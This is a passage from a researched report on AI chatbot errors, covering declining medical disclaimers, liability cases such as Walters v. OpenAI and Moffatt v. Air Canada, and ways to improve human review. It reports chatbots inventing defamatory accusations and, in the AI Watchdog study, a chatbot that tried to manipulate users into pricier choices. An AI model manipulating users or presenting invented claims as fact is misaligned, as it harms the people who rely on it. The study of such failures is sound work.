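Telling people to see a doctor also leaves open how soon they should go. Riddle reports a separate study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. A patient who needs an ambulance gains little from general advice to consult a professional, because the danger is in waiting too long.

Warnings and disclaimers are more likely to help with questions whose answers users can check quickly, such as whether a shop is open on Sunday. The same notices appear under answers about chest pain, where an error can do more harm and users are less able to check.

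### Medical disclaimers since 2022

Medical disclaimers became less common in chatbot answers between 2022 and 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released in those years and counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

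The baseline for the decline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Even before the decline, a user who asked whether two drugs were safe together almost never saw a disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The other three 2025 models gave almost none, but averaging the figures for all four gives about 10%.

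The decline concerns only one kind of notice. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their figures exclude any notice that a chatbot's website always shows below the conversation.

Other studies have found much higher rates of disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found almost none in late-2024 versions of the same model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5, on back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of answers about images. The results evidently depend on the questions, the model version and what researchers count as a disclaimer, so no single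 percentage describes chatbots in general.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), the largest recent count, examined 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. Of these, 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. When the question seemed to come from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended a professional, compared with 66% when it seemed to come from a clinician. Recommending a professional less often makes sense if the user really is a clinician, though trained physicians also accept wrong suggestions.

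Search engines now place generated answers above their results, where people may read them without having chosen to consult AI. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's summaries showed no health warning until users clicked "Show more", and then it appeared in smaller, lighter type below the additional advice. Anyone who read only the first summary did not see the warning, and so could not get past the first step in the table above. Google has said its summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify information.

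MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn argues that leaving out early warnings is dangerous because disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust", according to MIT News. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, he suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use, which is plausible but conjectural. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, so developers may also have considered them less necessary.

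The disappearance of these disclaimers has probably had only a small effect on what users do, since general warnings have changed behaviour little in experiments. Advertising may affect users more. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies that post disclaimers also promote their products, and that describing a tool as reliable encourages users to assume someone has already checked its answers.

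### Habituation and misplaced trust

Critics of disclaimers often say that people stop noticing them, which is called habituation. This is likely for a sentence that appears under every answer, right or wrong, but the direct evidence for AI notices is very limited. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs about money, health and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end or no disclaimer. For the paragraphs about AI, people rated the influence of the disclaimer at the top at 3.11 out of 5, which Todkar interprets as a sign that they had learned to ignore it.

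But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question was a poor measure of whether anyone noticed one. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect overall, and the study did not follow anyone over time. Bo and colleagues also warn that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect as users get used to it, but their experiment lasted about ten minutes, which was too short to test this.

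A notice might also raise trust by making a chatbot seem honest about its limits. One of Todkar's participants said that a disclaimer had this effect, but larger experiments suggest that this reaction is not typical. The explicit banners in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment reduced trust, and ChatGPT's own notice did not significantly change it in Spearing and colleagues' experiment.

Chatbot companies could test habituation by showing the notice to a random half of new users for several months and comparing how often the two groups check answers or correct mistakes. Outside researchers would find it much harder to learn whether the notice prevented any harm. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot's health advice injures someone, no record exists outside the company's platform and the user has no channel for reporting the injury.

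## What a disclaimer does to legal responsibility

A notice that has no effect on users can still change who pays when an answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people wrong tax advice, and everyone who follows it loses £100. The table uses invented figures to compare two notices with no notice.

| | Total losses | Company pays | Users bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, company liable | £100,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
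| 5% of users heed the notice, courts accept it as a defence | £95,000 | £0 | £95,000 |
| Half of users heed the notice, courts disregard it | £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

In the second row, the notice gives the company a successful legal defence but prevents almost no harm. In the third, it prevents half the harm and gives the company no defence. General warnings have had little effect on users in experiments, so real notices probably prevent about as little harm as the one in the second row. Whether they also protect the company depends on the courts.

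### Providers' terms

AI companies usually warn in their terms of use that output may be wrong, and they also limit their liability. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI told users not to rely on output "as a substitute for professional advice". It also capped its liability to each user, where the law allowed, at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the past year. In its 2023 terms for generative AI, Google told users not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic told users in its 2025 consumer terms to confirm independently that an output was accurate before relying on it.

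A cap on liability binds only people who agreed to it. Someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used the chatbot, and so may never have agreed to the cap. A warning about errors can still matter in court, because it affects how a reader should have understood the accusation.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts American radio programmes about gun rights. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* describes how a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by a gun-rights foundation. He pasted in parts of the complaint, the document that sets out the claims, and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after several more attempts it produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint,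 and within 90 minutes he knew the summary was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that were each enough to defeat the claim:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts".
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he did not challenge the expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false.
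3. Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage.

The warnings mattered most to the first ground. OpenAI had repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl had received replies stating that ChatGPT could not open the link and had no information after a certain date. Riehl also knew from experience that it gave made-up answers. On the second ground, the judge counted the warnings as part of the care OpenAI had taken.

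In a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters argued instead that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was circulating false information. The judge did not accept that knowing a product makes mistakes amounts to negligence. If it did, she wrote, OpenAI "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error, no matter how careful it was.

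The ruling depends heavily on who read the output. A landlord who asked ChatGPT about a prospective tenant could see the same notice, still believe a similar accusation and refuse the tenancy. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers Walters' case too weak to offer much guidance, though he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing them. Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more. The decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

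The case is weak evidence that the notices prevented harm. Riehl had the real complaint and knew the foundation, so he would probably have caught the error without them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), the user believed the chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

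The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless in giving it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points and rejected three defences:

- Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.
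- Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal could not consider what they said.

It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

In this decision, the tribunal did not mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong, so the case does not prove that disclaimers fail, though it is sometimes read that way. Such a warning could have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable, and a contract term excluding liability might have helped the airline if it had produced one. The tribunal decided only that a company is responsible for its chatbot's statements as it is for the rest of its website. Air Canada was also the best source on its own refund policy, whereas OpenAI had no special knowledge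 of the lawsuit that Riehl asked about.

### Rulings in 2026

A German court has since directly considered whether users should know to check. Google displays AI-generated summaries, called "AI Overviews", above its search results. When people searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected it to them. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

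Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

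The court also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A visible warning would have removed that part of the reasoning, though probably not the comparison with a front page. The publisher had an easier case than Walters because it wanted an injunction, not damages, and German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction. Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

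Days later, however, a Berlin court found that users understand similar summaries as compilations of other websites' information, not as Google's own commercial statements (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not strictly contradict each other.

A higher court in Hamm, Germany, took much the same approach as the Canadian tribunal. It held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading claims and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). That ruling is not final either, because the court permitted an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

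In the United States, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused in July to dismiss a claim over false sexual assault accusations made by Google's former chatbot, Bard. She applied ordinary defamation law and left new questions about AI for later, so the ruling does not settle how much a warning limits liability. A lawsuit over physical injury could be a harder test for disclaimers. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. If he proves this, OpenAI could not use the argument that defeated Walters, that nobody believed the output and nobody was hurt.

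### Laws that limit what a notice can do

Legislators can also decide that a notice will not protect a company. New York State Senate bill S7263, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), originally prohibited operators from letting a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice of law, medicine or certain other professions if a person gave it. Users could sue for damages, and an operator could not escape liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine.

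Senators narrowed the bill in May 2026. The New York State Senate's amended text prohibits operators only from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Its sponsor reintroduced it on 5 August as S10675, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which adds teachers to the professions covered. The new bill went to the same committee and would take effect 90 days after becoming law.

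Under S10675, a notice that the chatbot is not human would still not waive liability, but that rule would matter less than it did in the original bill. A chatbot that posed as a doctor could break the law even if it were labeled as AI, while one that gave the wrong dose without posing as anyone would not break it, with or without a disclaimer. The bill does not mention notices that output may be inaccurate or is not professional advice.

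The EU has gone further for physical injuries. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it defines software as a product. It will apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Companies cannot use a contract to limit or exclude this liability towards an injured person, so a cap like OpenAI's $100 would have no effect on such a claim.

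According to the recitals of the EU directive, which explain its purpose, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. However, courts must consider how a company presented its product when they decide whether it was defective. They may also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a company could argue that a user who ignored a clear instruction to check the output was partly at fault.

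The directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI errors cause. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's or the damage to reputation that Walters claimed.

Courts have also yet to decide whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective. According to the recitals, software is a product but information is not. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. The injured person could reply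 that the software generated the dose, so the fault lies in how the software works.

### Who can prevent errors most cheaply

The case for limiting disclaimers is partly about incentives. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because that person then has a reason to prevent it.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong. Each wrong answer costs a user £100, for a total of £100,000. The company could prevent 800 of the errors by spending £40,000 on better testing. Users don't know which answers are wrong, so they would have to check all 100,000. At £1 per check, that would cost £100,000, so users would save nothing overall even if checking prevented every loss.

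The company can prevent most of this harm more cheaply. If it is liable, testing reduces its total costs from £100,000 to £60,000, so it will test. If a disclaimer moves the losses to users, testing costs the company £40,000 and saves it nothing in compensation.

The Munich court used a similar argument. It found that only Google could influence the software behind its summaries, and that Google could compare each summary with its source pages.

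But companies have other reasons to reduce errors, such as competition and reputation. OpenAI worked to reduce hallucinations while its disclaimers were in place. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all errors. A user who leaves out a serious symptom could mention it more easily than any company could guess it. If companies had to pay for all harm from errors, users would have less reason to take simple precautions like describing their symptoms fully.

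Courts could also encourage better warnings. AEI, an American think tank, argues that the Georgia ruling rewards companies for being open about errors. This openness is most useful if the warning is specific. For example, ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't open the link, which gave him a good reason to doubt that particular summary.

### Could liability take away useful advice?

The main objection to liability is that companies might withdraw the service instead of improving it. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Techdirt, warns that liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* reports critics' concerns that the vague ban on "substantive" advice in New York's original bill would lead to censorship. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, suggested that the bill might do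 more to increase lawsuits than to stop unlicensed practice.

In the example above, suppose users value the 100,000 answers at £3 each, or £300,000 in total, but the company earns only £50,000 from them before paying for tests or damages. If it must pay for all the harm, its lowest possible cost is £60,000, so it closes the service. It does so because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit. Users avoid £100,000 in losses but give up £300,000 in benefits.

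People with no doctor or lawyer to ask would lose the most. If the company earned £70,000 instead, it could afford both the testing and the remaining damages, and the service would survive with 80% fewer errors. So the strength of the reply depends on how much companies earn and how much it costs them to reduce errors, which will differ between, say, general health questions and tax returns. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

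The reply is strongest against making companies liable for every error, however careful they were, and much weaker against making them liable only when they fail to take reasonable care or leave a false statement up after someone reports it. The publisher in Munich complained to Google on 2 February 2026, and a largely similar summary still appeared on 10 February. Google could have corrected that error without withdrawing AI Overviews. By the time of the hearing in April, a new summary warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

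### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also move to a reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. In her account, that person protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots lost control of the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their task and skills.

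Suppose, for example, that a clinic gives a doctor 15 minutes to approve 45 AI-drafted replies to patients, or 20 seconds for each. A 150-word draft takes nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, and checking a dose against the patient's record takes longer. The doctor approves a reply with the wrong dose, and the patient gets sick. The doctor's name is on the message, and the clinic's policy makes the doctor responsible for its accuracy.

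Whether this is a moral crumple zone depends on what else the doctor could have done. If the clinic expects all 45 replies by the end of the session, the doctor cannot review them properly and has little control. The clinic chose the software and set the pace, and the software company built the tool that wrote the dose. If the doctor can leave drafts for later or write replies by hand without penalty, the doctor deserves some of the blame. Clinicians in the American deployments described earlier left most drafts unused, so many of them can evidently decline a draft.

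Another useful test is whether a competent colleague would have caught the error under the same conditions. In Biro's experiment, most physicians missed each planted error. When most qualified people fail at a task, replacing or punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent the next failure. By contrast, a lawyer who files invented cases despite having plenty of time to look them up had control over the error and is not in a crumple zone.

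Employers are often liable for their staff's negligence, so the clinic or its insurer, rather than the doctor, may have to compensate the patient, while the doctor faces the complaint and any professional discipline. Liability would give the clinic some reason to allow doctors more time. But if everyone treats the case as one doctor's carelessness, the clinic may keep the 20-second pace and remind doctors to read more carefully.

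A disclaimer can leave a user bearing the loss for an error that the company was better able to prevent. This happens if a court rejects the user's claim because they failed to check an answer that they had no means of checking.

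## Which changes to review catch more errors

When a doctor has 20 seconds per draft, changing how the doctor reviews drafts might help the next patient, while blaming the doctor does little. Two remedies have shown some promise. Pay and feedback helped puzzle-solvers reject a chatbot's wrong answers, and warnings about a specific weakness helped with some tasks. Researchers have also tried giving people sources, marking doubtful passages, making people think before they see the AI's answer, planting known errors and adding automated checkers.

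Only some of these remedies have field evidence. Professionals have tried highlighting in a task close to their ordinary work, airports have long planted fake weapons in baggage scans, and real coding sessions have provided some data on automated checks. The evidence on sources, uncertain wording and forced thinking comes only from experimental tasks.

### Sources, explanations and uncertain wording

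A reviewer can check a claim faster if the evidence is one click away. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI supplied answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and three links. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

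| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and adding sources to answers that already had explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six points.

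People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. When answers came without an explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on a right answer and 30 seconds on a wrong one, perhaps because they had to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source. The links were real and relevant. An invented reference with a working link to a different paper, like some of those at NeurIPS, could have the opposite effect.

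Explanations can help reviewers catch errors when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking this easy. A page reference beside each statement in a case summary does so, but three paragraphs of fluent argument probably don't.

An AI can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight medical questions. Most of the people had help from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. Those who saw answers with no expression of doubt got 63.9% right, compared with 72.8% for those who saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" in half of the answers. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a smaller effect that could be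 due to chance. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%.

The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so the expressions gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people more cautious in general. When the system gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the first-person group still got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% for people who only saw plain answers. The wording did not significantly increase the time people took, but it made them less willing to use the system. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore hesitate to adopt the wording.

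### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting directs a reviewer's time to the passages most likely to be wrong. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to write two company summaries and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

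One group saw a plain draft. Another saw the draft with orange marks on statements that might be false, and a blue list of items the prompt had asked for but the draft had left out. Another group saw the same marks and list, plus purple marks on text that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

People with the plain draft missed 31% more errors than people with highlighting in one task and 10% more in the other. In the first task, that means they missed about 13 errors for every ten missed with highlighting. Highlighting had a much larger effect on omissions. People found 17% of them with the plain draft, 54% with orange and blue marks, and 48% with all three colours. The purple marks seem to have wasted people's effort, since the group that saw them took 43% longer than the plain-draft group on one task and 61% longer on the other. With orange and blue alone, the increase in time was not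 statistically significant.

This experiment is the best field evidence for any of these changes to how people review generated text, because professionals were doing familiar work at a realistic pace. However, people had helped an algorithm choose what to highlight, so the experiment tested how reviewers use good highlighting, not whether software can produce it on its own. Accenture also developed the tool it tested.

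Participants dealt with only about half of the omissions listed on the screen. The list also covered only what the prompt had asked for, so it would not have helped the physician who thought to ask a nauseous patient about pregnancy.

Highlighting can also make reviewers less careful with everything else. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), several programmers said they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. Participants often addressed the highlighted errors and then submitted incomplete code.

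One way to find doubtful claims is to have a model answer the same question several times and mark whatever changes. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that this is dangerous because a false claim that the model repeats every time stays unmarked, and a reader may assume that someone has checked it.

Reviewers still have to decide what to do about marked passages. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that seeing uncertainty differs from managing it, and their system links each doubtful passage to relevant context and possible responses. Highlighting without such help made Bo and colleagues' participants follow both good and bad advice less often.

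### Thinking before seeing the answer

If an AI's draft anchors the reviewer, one remedy is to show the draft later. Designers call features "cognitive forcing" when they make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, predates ChatGPT. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

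Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the results below combine them.

| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
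| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy showed no real difference because, by a rough calculation from these figures, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 98% of the time, forced thinking would cause far more errors than it prevented.

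Later experiments found a similar trade-off. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, people were more accurate if they had reached their own verdict before seeing its assessment. But in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found that delaying advice that was right 92.5% of the time did not significantly improve overall accuracy. They concluded that delay can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also ignore correct advice more often.

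When the AI is usually right, doctors may gain little from making their own diagnosis before seeing its opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%.

For generated text, judging first could mean listing what a letter should contain before opening the draft. This might help reviewers catch omissions in particular, because they would have something to compare the draft with, as the emergency physicians in Seoul did. But two minutes of preparation for each of the company's 10,000 messages would take 333 hours, four times as long as the review itself.

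Asking people questions about a draft takes less work, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

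According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But people who answered it were significantly less over-reliant only when compared with those who considered a changed step, not with those who answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the question was also associated with less accurate feedback. The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to add such questions.

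An alert that people can dismiss may work as well as one they must answer. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. People followed 71.7% of these suggestions without an alert, 53.7% when a second AI system raised an alert they could dismiss, and 63.0% when they had to write a reply to the alert. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, and each group had only about 30 people. The study tested manipulation, so the alerts might work differently for factual errors.

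### Seeded errors

Besides measuring catch rates, seeded errors can give reviewers the feedback they usually lack, provided that someone tells them which ones they caught.

Airport security uses a version called threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), says the purpose is to keep officers "focused and attentive" and to assess their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that attention is a problem because real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and because screeners seldom get feedback.

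*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from planted targets in laboratory searches, but notes that airports have mainly used them for training and monitoring. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the TSA collect complete results from its airports and analyse them nationally. Without such analysis, even long use in a very large programme provides little evidence about whether planted targets help screeners catch more real weapons.

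Companies could plant errors in generated text in a similar way. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks periodically insert errors into AI output, record how many their reviewers catch and share the anonymous results with the team. The article cites no trial of the idea. Some software that drafts police reports has an option to insert deliberate errors, but there seems to be no published trial of whether this makes officers catch more real errors.

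The closest evidence on generated output is mixed. A visible failure seemed to make programmers more careful in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but errors planted early had no such effect in Beck and colleagues' study, where participants got no feedback. Feedback may therefore matter more than the planted errors.

The choice of planted errors matters too. An absurd sentence in a police report tests only whether the officer read the report, while a plausible wrong time tests whether the officer compared it with the recording. If an employer plants only absurd errors, reviewers can score 100% without verifying anything.

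Seeding takes time because someone has to write realistic errors. It is also risky, since any planted errors that reviewers miss will go out with the text unless the software removes them first. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also raise more false alarms. A small number of seeds gives only an imprecise estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

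### Automated checkers and AI critics

The simplest automated checkers look things up. A program can check whether 40 references exist far faster than a person can, but it will miss an invented quotation attributed to a real court case unless it also checks the wording.

An AI critic is a language model that looks for faults in generated text. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes a system that compares different models' outputs, labels conflicts as major or minor, and writes a short comment summarising the likely errors. The system can then rewrite the passage.

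AI critics can catch errors that people tend to miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted flaws in generated answers and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve them. The model fixed 81.7% of the flaws without a hint, including 84% of the crucial omissions. It fixed 90.9% when given a short comment that identified the problem but not the solution. A reviewer may therefore be useful even if they can only say "I think the location is wrong."

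The 84% catch rate for omissions may not hold at work. A model can restore a missing fact if its training covered the subject, but it can't restore what a witness told a detective without the recording or transcript. A critic may also repeat the errors of the model it checks, especially if both were trained on the same false claim. Access to the original source probably helps more than a check by a similar model.

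Automated checks can be much better than people at some tasks, such as blocking the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The risk is that people then stop checking what the software has passed, as Cymek's students partly did after the robot's inspection. If reviewers correct every error that the software flags, the combined catch rate is:

combined catch rate = software's catch rate + (1 − software's catch rate) × reviewers' catch rate on text that passed

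Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60% of errors, and software that catches 50% is added to check the text first. If reviewers stay as careful as before, the combined rate is 80%. If their catch rate on text the software passes falls to 47%, the same proportional drop as among Cymek's students, the combined rate is about 74%. If they stop reading that text, the combined rate is 50%, lower than without the software. Software is therefore worth adding if it catches more than about 25% of errors when reviewers' catch rate falls to 47%, or more than 60% when they stop reading.

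False flags also take up reviewers' time and can make them dismiss true ones. Software that flagged 80% of the company's 200 wrong messages and 5% of its 9,800 correct ones would produce 160 true flags and 490 false ones. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which faulty monitors led people away from accurate content. *SpanUQ* recommends that designers avoid visual signs that suggest unflagged text has been verified, which seems sensible given how programmers interpreted missing highlights.

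### Two ways to spend the same hours

A company can also catch more of the serious errors by changing which outputs its reviewers examine. Suppose it again has 10,000 messages, 200 of them wrong, and 83 hours of reviewers' time. The reviewers can read every message for 30 seconds, or they can spend five minutes checking each of 1,000 messages against the customer's file while the company sends the other 9,000 unread.

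In this invented example, the company chooses to review the 1,000 messages that state a payment or a deadline. They contain 60 serious errors, which cost £500 each when somebody acts on them. The other 140 errors are minor and cost £20 each. Recipients act on half of the errors they receive. Quick reading catches 60% of the minor errors but only 20% of the serious ones, because a wrong sum looks as plausible as a right one. Checking against the file catches 80% of the serious errors.

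| | No review | Read everything quickly | Check 1,000 against the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Minor errors caught | 0 of 140 | 84 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Overall catch rate | 0% | 48% | 24% |
| Expected harm | £16,400 | £12,560 | £4,400 |

Checking the selected messages catches half as many errors but leaves about a third as much harm. It would probably also produce fewer false alarms, because reviewers would see fewer correct messages and have the file in front of them.

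The result depends on how well the company can predict where serious errors occur. With these figures, selective checking does better only if the 1,000 messages contain at least 20 of the 60 serious errors. A random selection would contain about six, so quick reading would be the better choice. A company that doesn't know where its serious errors are could audit a random sample against the files and use the results to choose which messages to check.

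## Whether review can keep up with more output and rarer errors

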